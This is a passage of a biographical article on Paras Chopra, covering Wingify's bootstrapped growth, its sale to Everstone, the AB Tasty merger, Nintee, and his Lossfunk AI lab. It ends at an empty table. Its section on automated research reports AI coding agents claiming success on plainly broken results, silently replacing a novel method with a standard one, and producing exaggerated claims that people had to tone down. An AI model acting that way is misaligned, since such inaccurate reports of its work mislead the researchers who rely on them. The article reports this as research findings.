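# Paras Chopra: from founding Wingify to running the Lossfunk AI lab

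## Education in Delhi and the first versions of Wingify, to early 2010

Paras Chopra is an Indian software entrepreneur who founded Wingify, the company behind the website-testing tool Visual Website Optimizer (VWO). He is known mostly for building the company from Delhi on customers' payments, with no venture capital before its 2025 sale to the private-equity firm Everstone Capital (Hustle Memo, *Paras Chopra*). He now runs Lossfunk, which he describes as "an AI lab for independent minds interested in foundational questions" in profile text copied in Stackforce's *Paras Chopra*.

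VWO is a tool for A/B testing, which shows two versions of a web page to randomly split visitors and compares what they do. Chopra had a degree in biotechnology and no background in marketing when he started working on the tool. Most of the detail about those years comes from interviews he gave after VWO was making money, and the dates in them sometimes conflict.

### School, college and first jobs

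Chopra told Mitra (2013), in *Solo Founder, Bootstrapping to $7 Million in India*, that he got access to a computer in his eighth year of school and preferred programming to games. His first language was Visual Basic, in which the programmer drags buttons and text boxes onto a window and writes the code that links them. He soon came across neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, and spent his afternoons and evenings building them in Visual Basic. He later learned Python for harder tasks.

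Chopra's parents wanted him to study computing, but he enrolled in biotechnology at Delhi College of Engineering and graduated in 2008. He told Omer Khan, host of the SaaS Podcast, that by the end of school he thought he knew everything about computers, so he picked a different field.

He returned to computing by specialising in computational biology. He wrote programs to simulate the functions of proteins and anomalies in genes, and applied neural networks to large biological data sets. He told Mitra that this work got him interested in data mining and analytics. It also led to two papers in the journal *In Silico Biology*. In one, Chopra and Kamma (2006), he and a fellow student at the college reviewed synthetic biology, the attempt to build biological systems that do not occur in nature.

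The second paper, written with Andreas Bender of the Novartis research institutes in Massachusetts, was about predicting the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and stretches of the chain fold into a few recurring local shapes, known as its secondary structure. In *Evolved Cellular Automata for Protein Secondary Structure Prediction*, Chopra and Bender (2007) predicted those shapes from the amino-acid sequence alone, using a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each update their state by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. They evolved the rules with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines whatever has worked best so far. The method put 58.21% of positions into the right one of three classes on one standard data set and 56.51% on another, compared with about 33% for guessing evenly among the classes. Chopra and Bender concluded that a rather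 simple algorithm was applicable to a complex problem.

In his author biography for VWO, Chopra calls himself a gold medallist of the college. In an older biography on the document-sharing site Eloquens, he says he came first in his department, so the medal was probably for biotechnology rather than the whole college.

Chopra spent his long holidays on startups. The magazine Businessworld counted four in four years, each launched during a break and set aside when term resumed. He now thinks of them as projects more than companies. The one he talks about most is Kroomsa, a website for rock bands from Indian colleges. He coded it in about a month, approached bands and listeners, and lost interest when it failed to grow. He had never worked out who would pay. In *Visual Website Optimizer*, an interview for the business site Mixergy from around the start of 2012, he told Andrew Warner that he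 was committed enough to the idea of a startup to turn down a paid internship at a Cambridge University laboratory.

Mitra's introduction places Chopra's time as an analyst at Grail Research before Kroomsa. If that order is right, he was still a student when he worked there. After graduating, he joined Aspiring Minds, which made computer-based employment tests that adjusted their difficulty to each test taker. He worked there as a research and development engineer for about a year and a half, and wrote the first version of Wingify in the evenings and on weekends.

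### The first Wingify

Chopra got the idea from a list of things he liked doing, which he spent about a month writing. Marketing optimisation came out near the top because it combined analytics, technology and marketing. He had already turned towards marketing because none of his failed projects had found an audience.

Chopra started from Google Analytics, the free service that reports where a site's visitors come from and what they do there. He told Mitra that these reports were hard to act on because changing the site took custom work. The products that helped with this were mainly for large companies. He wanted to give small and medium businesses one platform that showed them what visitors were doing and let them change the site in response.

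So Chopra put everything on one dashboard: analytics, A/B testing, segmentation (sorting visitors into groups) and behavioural targeting (showing different content to different visitors). Anyone who logged in saw 25 to 30 options, with no guidance on where to begin.

Chopra posted Wingify on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and startup founders, in October 2009, according to MYB International's *What 'Wingify' Can Tell You About Taking Feedback*. He told Mitra that he had billed it as a "conversion rate real-time optimization platform" and that nobody knew what that meant. One reader complained of needing 14 page views and about 29 minutes to find the product tour. Chopra (2020) writes in *How VWO has evolved over the years* that the launch brought in 15 to 20 users, who told him the product did too many things and confused them.

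Interviews with Chopra differ on how much work was wasted. He told Warner that he had been coding for three or four months, the MYB International interview says up to six, and he told both Mitra and Khan that it was about seven or eight. The longest figure fits best with his statement that he started Wingify in early 2009. He consistently says that his mistake was not showing the product to anyone until he had finished it. He told Khan that a mock-up of a single screen would have drawn the same criticism months earlier.

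He threw the code away and kept one feature, A/B testing. He has given slightly different but compatible explanations for that choice. He told Khan that he had asked the people who signed up why they weren't using Wingify, and that they kept saying they wanted A/B testing. He described a market survey to Warner. In 2020 he added that he liked the idea of settling everyday decisions by experiment, as scientists do.

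That competitor was Google Website Optimizer, which was free. To test a new headline with it, a marketer had to make a second copy of the page and upload it to the company's server. Google's tool then split the traffic between the two addresses. In practice, the marketer had to ask the IT department and wait. Chopra, a capable programmer, tried to set up a test himself and couldn't. The other products were enterprise tools costing thousands of dollars. He saw room for a tool that a small business could afford and a marketer could run alone.

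Warner asked Chopra about entering a market where Google gave its product away. Chopra answered that a new company needs only a small group of customers that the big competitor serves badly, and that a paid tool could also afford to give them proper support. He conceded to Khan that things would have gone differently if Google had changed its product so that marketers didn't depend on their IT teams.

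### Visual Website Optimizer

Chopra wrote the replacement in a month. To save time on everything except the core, he used a $5 website theme, set the product's name in plain Arial as the logo, and modelled the layout on the subscription software of the American company 37signals.

The best early description is by Patrick McKenzie, a programmer who had criticised the first Wingify on Hacker News and who reviewed VWO on his blog, Kalzumeus, on 9 December 2009. Setting up a test went like this:

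1. VWO opened the user's own web page in a browser.
2. The user clicked the element to test, such as a headline, and chose to add a variation.
3. The user typed the new version into an editor that worked like a word processor.
4. The user copied a piece of JavaScript, the code that browsers run, from VWO and pasted it into the page.

McKenzie tried VWO on one of his own headlines, changing "computer" to "PC or Mac". On the technical side, he was impressed that it worked on his live page without any preparation. The pasted script altered the chosen element in the visitor's browser, so the server needed only one copy of the page. This removed the step that had made Google's tool so awkward.

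McKenzie had written his own A/B testing library for programmers because he thought Google Website Optimizer compromised too much to suit non-technical marketers, but Chopra's intended customers found Google's product too technical. McKenzie's example was an estate agent with a five-page site who wants to test the invitation to join a mailing list without hiring a freelancer. He predicted that for such customers VWO would "crush the life out of all other solutions".

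In his review, McKenzie also criticized the step in which users specified web addresses as still too hard for beginners, and he scolded Chopra for a design that borrowed heavily from Basecamp, the project-management product from 37signals. He advised Chopra to charge more than Chopra thought the tool was worth, since a single extra customer could be worth hundreds of dollars to a small business. McKenzie was not a detached reviewer, because Chopra had been emailing him for advice, which McKenzie gave for free.

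Chopra told Mitra that he started coding the second version in December 2009. Given the date of the review, that would leave at most nine days before McKenzie had a working copy. Either the month of coding began in November or McKenzie saw a very early build. MYB International dates the beta to five months after the October launch, which looks too late.

### What the test measures

Once the script was in place, VWO sent half the visitors to the original page, version A, and half to the altered one, version B. It then compared their conversion rates, the share of visitors in each group who took an action the site's owner wanted, such as buying or signing up. Both versions have to run at the same time, and Chopra included this condition in his definition of the method in Smashing Magazine's *The Ultimate Guide To A/B Testing* (2010). If a shop ran A one week and B the next, a holiday or a new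 advertisement could cause the difference. When visitors are split randomly over the same period, such events affect both groups alike, and the remaining difference is the effect of the change plus chance.

Luck can account for much of the difference in results between two versions. In an invented example, a shop shows versions A and B to 1,000 visitors each, and 50 people buy on A and 65 on B. The conversion rates are 5% and 6.5%, so B's lift, its improvement relative to A, is 30%.

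The gap in absolute terms is 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such test to the next by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.065 × 0.935 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0104,

or about 1.04 percentage points. Dividing 1.5 by 1.04 gives a z-score of about 1.44. If the two versions were in truth equally good, a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would still turn up in roughly 15% of tests (a two-sided p-value of about 0.15). The usual cut-off is 5%, so the shop can't rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from B being about half a point worse to B being three and a half points better. Had the two rates held steady, the shop would have needed around 1,850 visitors per version to get past the cut-off.

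The business blog A Smart Bear has a shortcut that needs no square roots. It treats a result as significant only if D² is larger than N, where N is the total number of conversions and D is half the difference in conversions between the two versions. In the invented test, N is 115 and D² is 56.25, so it fails this check too. A test in which one version leads by six clicks to one also fails.

On Chopra's advice, Warner used VWO to test a red button against a blue one on his own site. The red button got about 50% more clicks at first, but the difference later disappeared and he dropped the red. He gave no visitor numbers, so nobody can rework the test, but a lead based on few clicks often shrinks as more come in. Warner also said that doubling the size of a line of text above a form brought in 30% more email addresses, and he kept that change. He gave no visitor numbers for that test either,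 and a lift of 30% was inconclusive in the invented shop.

Chopra's early readers also worried about small samples. He had published a case study in which an online store cut its bounce rate, the share of visitors who leave after seeing one page, by 20%, with only 125 to 150 visitors per version. In his reply, *What You Really Need To Know About The Mathematics Of A/B Split* (VWO, 26 January 2010), he attributed the objection to a superficial knowledge of statistics and warned against judging a test by its visitor count alone. He was right that the count alone isn't enough to judge a test. With 140 visitors per version, a relative cut of 20% from a bounce rate of 80% gives a z-score of about 3, which is strong evidence. The same relative cut from 50% gives about 1.7, which isn't enough. But his readers had reason to ask, because small samples make it much easier to mistake luck for a result.

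### From beta to full-time work

During these months VWO was in a free, invitation-only beta. Chopra let in five or ten people at a time so he could keep up with their comments, and he used the limited access to promote the product. In a guest article for the design site UX Booth, he explained how to choose what to test and then offered readers an invitation code. He wrote similar articles for other sites, mostly teaching the method and leaving any mention of VWO to the author's note at the end.

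By March 2010 Chopra had more than 1,000 users but no revenue, and he could no longer keep up with their questions while holding a day job. One early user, writing from a Microsoft address, had told him that he had "gold" in his hands. He resigned from Aspiring Minds that month, reasoning that some of his users would pay because they were businesses. He needed only enough paying customers to replace his salary of about 50,000 rupees a month.

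## Wingify's growth without investors and its sale, 2010 to 2026

Chopra also gave his salary target as $1,000 a month in Inc42's *Paras Chopra Of Wingify On Stepping Down As The CEO*. That is close to the 50,000 rupees in the other version, which was worth about $1,100 in 2010. When he launched paid plans that year, ten customers signed up on the first day. He told Mitra that he had made $4,000 by the end of the first month, nearly four times his target.

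Chopra charged $39 a month and admits he had no economic reason for the price. He followed 37signals, which kept its prices under $100, although he might have tried asking for a couple of thousand dollars a year. If everyone paid $39, the first month's revenue came from a little over 100 subscriptions. He had few costs to recover because he was living with his parents and had spent about $20 on a domain name.

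### How fast the company grew

Wingify's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $1 million in 18 months, according to Inc42's *The Making Of A $500Mn SaaS Powerhouse* (2026). By Mitra's interview in December 2013, the company was making about $7 million a year.

Growth was slower after that. Technians reported monthly recurring revenue of $1 million in 2017, or $12 million a year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) was about $18 million by Chopra's 2018 interview with Inc42 and reached $42 million in spring 2024. *Indian Techie Who Started Bootstrapped SaaS Company in 2009 Sells it* (Yadav, 2025) quotes Chopra's celebratory post, "My bootstrapped side project has come a long way!" Everstone Capital (2025) put ARR at over $50 million when it announced its purchase of Wingify in January 2025.

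Going from $7 million to $50 million in eleven years works out at

(50 / 7)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.196,

or about 20% a year on average. The rate was roughly 25% a year up to 2018 and 15% a year for the next six years. It then picked up, with ARR rising 19% in the nine months before the sale.

Much of the increase seems to have come from bigger customers. In 2018 Wingify had 6,000 paying clients, who spent an average of $3,000 a year. In 2025 Everstone counted a little over 3,000 brands using VWO, which would make the average more than $16,000. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes a second product, but the difference is large. The original $39-a-month plan cost $468 a year. By 2025, according to Yadav, Wingify had enterprise plans costing $70,000, along with a free plan for sites with up to 50,000 visitors.

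The company was also profitable. Upadhyay reports in *Everstone acquires Paras Chopra’s Wingify for $200 Mn* that revenue was 288.61 crore rupees (about $35 million; a crore is ten million) for the year to March 2024, up 31% from the year before. Profit after tax was 61.04 crore rupees, or 21% of revenue. The revenue figure is compatible with the $42 million in ARR that Chopra announced that spring, because ARR projects current subscriptions forward, while the accounts record revenue from the past twelve months.

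### Why Chopra took no venture capital

Chopra gave his fullest explanation for growing Wingify without investors to a venture capitalist, Amit Somani, in Prime Venture Partners' *Paras Chopra, Chairman Wingify on inverted passion, hiring and transition* (2020). He said that whenever an investor offered him money, he didn't know what he would do with it. He was writing the code, building the website, giving demonstrations and publishing articles himself, and he was enjoying it.

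He doesn't object to venture capital in principle. He told Somani that founders give too much weight to the choice of whether to raise it, and that it should depend on whether the money would help them build what they want. He also thinks venture-funded startups are a bet on a small chance of creating a very big company, which wasn't why he started Wingify. He told Inc42 that funding works like a medicine that amplifies whatever is already going on in a company, good or bad, and that "it cannot give you a new insight".

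This argument works best for a product that is cheap to build and sell, as VWO was. One programmer had written it in a month, and his articles brought in the first users. Subscriptions then paid for growth. Wingify's sales staff stayed in India and closed even deals worth $80,000 to $100,000 by phone. Chopra said this worked only if marketing had already interested the customer, because "you can't convince someone out of the blue from India". He aimed at mid-sized companies, which he thought many marketing-software firms ignored, and lower costs in India let him charge less than American rivals. A company that needed years of expensive research before its first sale couldn't have funded itself this way.

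VWO's income also let Chopra try other products. He set a goal of ten in 18 months, reasoning that no product lasts forever and that the best time to look for new revenue is when you need it least. To avoid disturbing the VWO team, he opened a separate office in Pune, which he chose using a spreadsheet that scored cities on factors such as weather and commuting. There he worked with two engineers and a product manager on PushCrew, which sends notifications to bring back shoppers who leave a site without buying. It had paying customers by 2017. He says about ten other experiments failed, and by 2018 he wanted to run fewer.

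Chopra talks more about hiring than about money when he describes his mistakes at Wingify. He took applicants at their word in interviews, and he advertised for a "marketing head" without working out what the person would need to do. Impressive candidates applied from companies nothing like his. His example is someone from Pepsi applying to a company that sells a $10-a-month product. Wingify later had candidates spend a day or two on a problem it was then facing, and gave their past experience much less weight.

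Staying independent probably limited how big Wingify could get. Optimizely, an American rival that took venture capital, has passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Chargebee. That is about eight times Wingify's figure at the sale. But Optimizely sells a suite of products and has grown partly through acquisitions, so the gap overstates the difference between the two testing businesses. Wingify made its first acquisition in December 2025, when it already belonged to Everstone. Its chief executive, Sparsh Gupta, told Inc42 that mergers were harder for a bootstrapped business.

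By forgoing investors, Chopra kept control of Wingify. He reportedly still owned 71% of the company after 15 years, and each venture round would have reduced that share. It is less clear whether outside money would have made the company larger. Growth of 15% a year is slow for a software startup, and more salespeople might have raised it. But Chopra had already funded about ten failed experiments, and he might have spent the extra money on more of them.

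### Sparsh Gupta and the change of chief executive

Mitra called Chopra a "solo founder" in 2013, while most recent articles name Gupta as co-founder. Both descriptions have some basis. Chopra wrote the first two versions of the product alone. Gupta started as chief technology officer, then became a business partner, and for a time also did the work of a chief operating officer. In its 2025 announcement, Everstone Capital called Chopra "Founder" and Gupta "Co-founder & CEO".

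Some later accounts place Gupta at Wingify from the beginning. Yadav describes a two-person team in 2009, and Inc42 reports that Chopra left his job that year to start the company with Gupta. But Chopra dates his resignation to March 2010 and describes the early work as his own. Wingify also seems to use "co-founder" as a title for senior partners. VWO also gave the title to Ankit Jain, the chief technology officer, in its list of leaders for the 2026 merger.

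Chopra took December 2017 and January 2018 off to write a book, which he turned into a blog instead, and the company ran smoothly without him. In February he announced that Gupta would take over as chief executive and that he would become chairman, according to Inc42's *A Start Is When You Start*. He said Gupta had been doing the job for some time and that at Wingify "you become a leader first and then get the title". He didn't want to be involved where things could go better without him, and he added that a company that grows without its founder running it is perhaps any founder's dream.

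In 2020 Chopra told Prime Venture Partners that he was still involved in machine learning, marketing and corporate governance. He said that as chairman he could step in where he would make a difference, without having to check that everything else was in order.

### Honours

Forbes India put Chopra on its 30 Under 30 list in 2014, and Forbes included him in 30 Under 30 Asia in 2016.

Wingify won an Economic Times startup award in 2017, almost certainly the one called Bootstrap Champ. Technians quotes Chopra as saying at the time that winning "in bootstrap category" was special because he admired all bootstrapped companies. A profile of him on me.sh calls the award "Startup of the Year", but ET Startup Awards' *Award Categories* lists that as a separate prize, for the startup with the greatest growth over the past year and the potential to become a blue-chip company.

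### The sale to Everstone

Everstone Capital announced on 24 January 2025 that it had acquired a majority stake in Wingify. Gupta and the other executives kept most of their shares. Chopra remained a shareholder and board member but, Upadhyay reported, would have no operational role. Early coverage was partly wrong. The original 23 January story in Inc42's *[Update] Everstone Acquires Bootstrapped SaaS Major Wingify For $200 Mn* described Chopra as leaving the company, and an update the next day corrected this.

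Everstone didn't disclose what it paid. The usual figure of about $200 million comes from TechCrunch, which first reported the deal. Asian Legal Business reported that the stake was 80%, and a year later The Economic Times also reported that Everstone had paid around $200 million in cash for around 80%.

If the buyer paid $200 million for 80% of the shares, the whole company was worth $250 million (200 / 0.8), or five times its ARR of $50 million. If the whole company was instead valued at $200 million, that was four times its ARR, and the 80% stake cost $160 million. The reports mostly support the first reading.

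Chopra made less than $200 million on either reading. His 71% holding would have been worth about $178 million in the first case and $142 million in the second, before tax, and he didn't sell all of it. Everstone's 80% must also have included shares from other owners. According to The Economic Times, Chopra sold most of a stake he held with his father, so some of the money may have been his father's. Everstone said the deal included "a significant investment" in VWO's products and international growth. If the $200 million covered that investment, part of it went to the company rather than the sellers. Chopra still made a great deal of money, some of which now pays for his AI research, but the amount isn't clear from the public figures.

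Chopra kept only a small stake. On 27 March 2026, Everstone held 74.0% of Wingify and the founders together held 8.5%, according to Inc42's *Wingify* (2026), which lists Chopra among the three largest shareholders. The 74.0% can be reconciled with the reported 80% by excluding the 10.1% of equity set aside for employees' share options, which raises Everstone's share to about 82%.

### The merger with AB Tasty

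VWO and AB Tasty (2026) announced on 20 January 2026 that they had agreed to combine. AB Tasty, a French company, also sells A/B testing and personalisation software, and the two had competed for years. About 70% of AB Tasty's business was in Europe, mostly with large companies, especially online retailers. VWO made 60% of its sales in the United States and sold mainly to mid-sized firms. Gupta told Inc42 that each company could now sell the other's features to its existing customers. AB Tasty, for example, had product search and recommendation tools that VWO lacked.

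Gupta put the combined company's value at $500 million, with revenue of almost $120 million and around 4,000 customers. The valuation is a little over four times revenue, close to the multiple in the 2025 sale.

Wingify raised 1,381 crore rupees, about $150 million, by selling new shares to its existing shareholders, and Everstone put in $135 million of it, according to Venture Intelligence's *Software testing platform maker Wingify raises $150-M from Everstone, others*. Gupta told The Economic Times that neither business needed capital to grow and that the investment was largely to buy out some of AB Tasty's shareholders. In its merger announcement, VWO said that Everstone had backed it "since 2021". This looks like a mistake, because Everstone announced its investment in January 2025 and, in every other account, Wingify had no outside funding until then.

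Gupta also responded to the concern that customers would use AI to build their own testing tools. He argued that companies wouldn't replace a product if a faulty replacement could hurt their revenue, and said this concern had not affected Wingify's business. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he was speaking only about two months after announcing the merger.

The deal hadn't closed in January, although some reports already described the companies as merged. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised VWO, wrote on 10 February that the agreement was binding but subject to closing conditions. In April Everstone was still waiting for regulators to approve its purchase of AB Tasty shares, according to Infinity Compliance's *Everstone leads $150 million infusion in SaaS firm Wingify*. By 16 September the companies were operating as one, and Wingify (2026) announced that its name would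 be the global brand for the combined business. The merger most likely closed between April and September. Customers can still use both products while the company brings them together, according to VWO's *Wingify*.

Chopra isn't among the executives of the merged company. Gupta runs it, and AB Tasty's two founders oversee revenue, customers and strategy. In October, VCCircle's *Decoding Wingify’s growth strategy after Everstone deal* (2026) still named Gupta as chief executive and reported a push into large enterprises and more countries. Chopra was a shareholder in March 2026, but the merger announcements don't cover the board, so it is unclear whether he still has the board seat he kept in 2025.

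## From Nintee to Lossfunk, 2023 to 2026

Chopra took outside money for his next company, Nintee, which made an AI coach for building better habits. It raised $3 million in April 2023, according to Inc42's *Peak XV-Backed Nintee Shuts Operations, To Return Remaining Capital To Investors*. Its backers included Peak XV Partners, a large Indian venture capital firm, and Kunal Shah, founder of the payments company CRED. Inc42 dates Nintee's founding to 2022, but the company launched in April 2023.

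The first version was a weight-loss coach, which the team later widened to habits in general. Chopra writes in Inverted Passion's *2024 wrapped* (2024) that the app attracted only people who were already strongly motivated and would have changed without it. The team then tried products for learning, but Chopra found that a new consumer app had to compete with YouTube, Instagram and Fortnite for people's attention.

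Chopra closed Nintee in April 2024. He said in his announcement that he "couldn't build conviction that it could be a VC-scale business" (quoted in Upadhyay, 2024, *Paras Chopra's Nintee shuts down, to return investors' money*). He returned about 75% of the funding. If the $3 million was all Nintee had raised, investors got back about $2.25 million, and a team of around ten had spent about $750,000 in a year. Reports at the time put severance at four months' pay, but he wrote in his own review that it was six. Employees could also move to Wingify.

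Chopra now thinks he shouldn't have raised venture capital or hired a team before he knew people wanted the product. He could have paid for the early work himself, but he wanted the accountability that comes with other people's money. Instead, he got a valuation target for the next funding round and had to grow quickly while he was still looking for something to sell. He says money wasn't the constraint at Nintee, so he had gone against his own earlier advice about when to raise it.

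### Turing's Dream

After closing Nintee, Chopra read AI research papers and ran his own experiments on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. He also took a space near his home in Bangalore and started a six-week residency for programmers, out of what he called a "selfish desire to be around smart people".

Chopra named the residency Turing's Dream. It had about ten seats, and he planned the first batch for September 2024. Residents had to know how to code and commit at least 15 hours a week to an AI project, but they could take part remotely. Two batches had finished by the end of 2024. The residency still runs under the Lossfunk name, but Lossfunk now expects residents to work from its Bangalore space at least a few days a week.

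### The plan for an Indian reasoning model

Soon after the sale of Wingify in January 2025, Chopra announced a much bigger project. He wanted to set up an Indian lab to build reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Inc42's *Paras Chopra Plans Reasoning Model AI Lab After Leaving Wingfy* lists the methods he meant to explore:

- tools, such as a calculator or search engine that the model can call on
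- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers
- distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one
- pruning, which removes the parts of a model that contribute least
- neurosymbolic reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic.

American labs had billion-dollar budgets for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Chopra argued that a lab without that money would have to find a new approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a comparatively cheap reasoning model, which helped his case. But well-funded labs also use most of the methods on his list, and distillation needs a strong model to imitate. A small budget might push a lab towards new ideas, but it also limits how many the lab can test.

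As of 6 February 2025, Chopra was assembling a team to write a proposal for the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's programme to develop AI. He wanted access to the 10,000 subsidised GPUs that it was about to put online. He told the newspaper Mint that building a foundation model, a large general model on which others can build applications, "has to be government supported", according to Ghosh (2025), in *Wingify's Chopra eyes tech subsidy for new AI venture*. The venture was by then called Lossfunk.

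The government had received 506 proposals by the end of April, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* and the magazine Entrepreneur together name 12 chosen developers, and Lossfunk isn't among them. That list may be incomplete, since IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* refers to 20 approved proposals. The money for a large reasoning model, 34.58 crore rupees (about $4 million), went to Fractal Analytics. Chopra doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he submitted his proposal or got any of the GPUs. *Lossfunk*, the lab's page on the model and data sharing site Hugging Face, had three datasets and no models in June 2026.

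### Why the plan changed

By November 2025 Chopra had ruled out the project he had announced in January. In Lossfunk's charter, he wrote that the lab wouldn't build foundation models or products and didn't intend to raise venture capital. He compared the lab to the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre that studies complex systems, rather than to OpenAI.

He explained part of this change in Inverted Passion's *2025 review life is a holiday* (2025). Turing's Dream had started to attract people who wanted to build startups, and he no longer enjoyed talking about finding a market for a product. He wrote that discussions of reinforcement learning and scaling laws "made me come alive". He had also done research as a student but had no time for it after starting Wingify.

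That explains why he turned away from startups, but not why he dropped the foundation model, which is also a research project. He came closest to explaining this on *Innovators Playground*, a podcast from the National Payments Corporation of India, recorded after the country's 2026 AI Impact Summit. He said that India has tens of thousands of top-end GPUs, while the United States will have millions, and that by the time an Indian lab reaches today's frontier with LLMs, the leaders will have moved on. He would rather see India work on "orthogonal directions", such as how the human brain runs on 20 watts.

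In early 2025 Chopra thought the shortage of computing power could help an Indian lab compete on reasoning models. A year later he thought the same shortage made competing with LLMs at all hopeless. But he hasn't given up on the larger ambition. On the same podcast he said a really ambitious outcome would be the next OpenAI, DeepMind or DeepSeek coming out of India.

In arguing for AI research in India, Chopra says the country produces far less science than its population should allow, mainly because its best students leave for the United States after their first degree. He said he thought India had won no Nobel prizes since independence. That is wrong, since Amartya Sen won the economics prize in 1998, but no Indian citizen has won one in the sciences in that time. Chopra wants the government to remove the caps on professors' salaries so that universities can compete with AI companies for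 staff. Through Lossfunk, he is trying to give young researchers a reason to stay in India.

### How the lab works

Chopra pays for Lossfunk himself. Full-time researchers get a stipend but no share options. The lab reviews the stipend once a year and tries to keep it in line with the cost of living. Chopra tells applicants in the charter that Lossfunk won't compete with commercial labs on pay. Most people stay for 6 to 24 months, then join a company, enter a graduate programme or found a startup.

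People join the lab through year-long fellowships for those just before or after a doctorate, student internships of three to six months, or the residency, which still lasts six weeks. By the end of 2025 the lab had 23 full-time researchers, had taken more than 100 part-time residents in five batches, and had written 12 papers.

If someone wants to commercialise a piece of research, Lossfunk sets up a separate company, as a university might. The founding team gets most of the equity and the lab keeps 5% to 10% as a licensing fee. An outside investor has to commit money first. Chopra expects such companies to be rare.

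He describes the lab as a place with no gatekeepers and nobody to ask for permission, which is true for him but less so for the people he funds. Applicants have to write a research plan that fits one of about 50 themes he has published, and he told the podcast's host that this keeps their interests aligned with his. Researchers at Lossfunk depend on one person's money and curiosity, though they don't have to publish for the sake of it or help sell a product, as they might at a university or a company.

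Lossfunk narrowed its official focus in 2026. In March, its home page listed 12 areas, including questions about a mathematical multiverse, the consciousness of ant colonies, and AI agents that can finish long tasks. By June, it had cut the list to three: AI that adapts to new domains, creativity in artificial systems, and the biological foundations of intelligence. AI safety had its own entry in March but not in June.

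Of the lab's 13 papers on the March list, nine appeared at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference and usually easier to get into. Two were preprints, which are papers posted online without a conference or journal accepting them. *IPO: Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier* was in the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The remaining paper is labelled only "ICLR, 2026", so it isn't clear which part of that conference took it.

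By June there were two more main-conference papers, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* at the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) 2026 and a philosophy paper at ICML 2026. Chopra makes the same distinction in the charter, where he treats workshops as places for feedback and normally pays for travel only when a paper gets into a main conference or a leading science journal. He co-authored both lines of experimental work described below, which consist of workshop papers and preprints.

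### Four attempts at automated research

In the preprint *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to get language models to take a machine-learning project from first idea to finished paper with as little human help as possible. They used six agents, each a copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own instructions and access to shared files. The agents combined two published papers into an idea, turned it into hypotheses, planned the experiments, judged the results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text.

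Trehan and Chopra started from more than 135 papers and picked four ideas after asking the original papers' authors for their opinions. Three failed. The fourth became a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) stops working on some models. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept.

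One of the failed projects went wrong at several points but still produced output that looked like research. The idea was to train an AI planner together with a model of an unpredictable environment, so that the planner would learn to avoid rare disasters. The code completed less than 1% of the training steps in an hour. Claude Code treated this as a bug and replaced the planner with a simpler, standard method, which removed most of what was new. The test environment was also so easy that both the new system and the one it was meant to beat had a catastrophe rate of zero, so the results couldn't show which was better at avoiding disasters. Claude Code also ran the experiment only once, with a single random seed.

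Trehan and Chopra saw similar problems across the four projects. The models went back to outdated software libraries even after being told to use new ones, and forgot earlier decisions as the work went on. The models also reported success when the results were plainly broken. In one case, they went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95% below its published level.

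People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. On the conference's checklist, the system got the highest rating for AI involvement (at least 95%) in experimental design, execution and writing. The checklist describes the human work on the text as a final check and minor copy-editing. But Trehan and Chopra report that a person and Claude Code did two rounds of editing together, partly to tone down exaggerated claims. A person also had to point out faulty output in the one project that succeeded.

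Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four projects are too few to give a success rate, and they didn't test which changes to the system helped. The Claude models were Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Models released in 2026 can work reliably on much longer tasks, so one success in four is a poor guide to what a similar system could do now. The advice to check raw results instead of the model's own summary is less outdated, since it doesn't depend on how long a model can work.

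### EsoLang-Bench and the agents that got around it

Chopra had a more prominent role in the second line of work. He is one of two corresponding authors on *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which appeared at two ICLR workshops. *EsoLang-Bench* tests whether language models can program in languages they have rarely seen. Models do very well in Python, but their training data contains so much Python that a high score could partly reflect memory.

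Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked for solutions in five esoteric languages, which people invent mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that work on a tape of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions. They counted 684,596 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

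The best of the five models they tested solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 9 of the 80 (11.2%), and the models solved problems only in the easiest of four tiers. Showing a model three worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Letting it run its program and correct the errors up to five times helped a little more.

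Sharma and Chopra interpreted the small gains as "a real capability ceiling". As they acknowledge, these languages are also hard by design (a good Python programmer would struggle with Brainfuck too), so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

In June 2026 a follow-up preprint, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, showed that the ceiling depended heavily on how the models had to work. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six models the same problems in four of the languages, this time as coding agents. Each agent could edit files, run programs any number of times and keep its work from one problem to the next, but it could submit each solution to hidden tests only three times. Sharma was the primary author, and the paper credits Chopra and Thorat with "equal advising".

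OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took part in both studies:

| Language | Best score in the first study | Score as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
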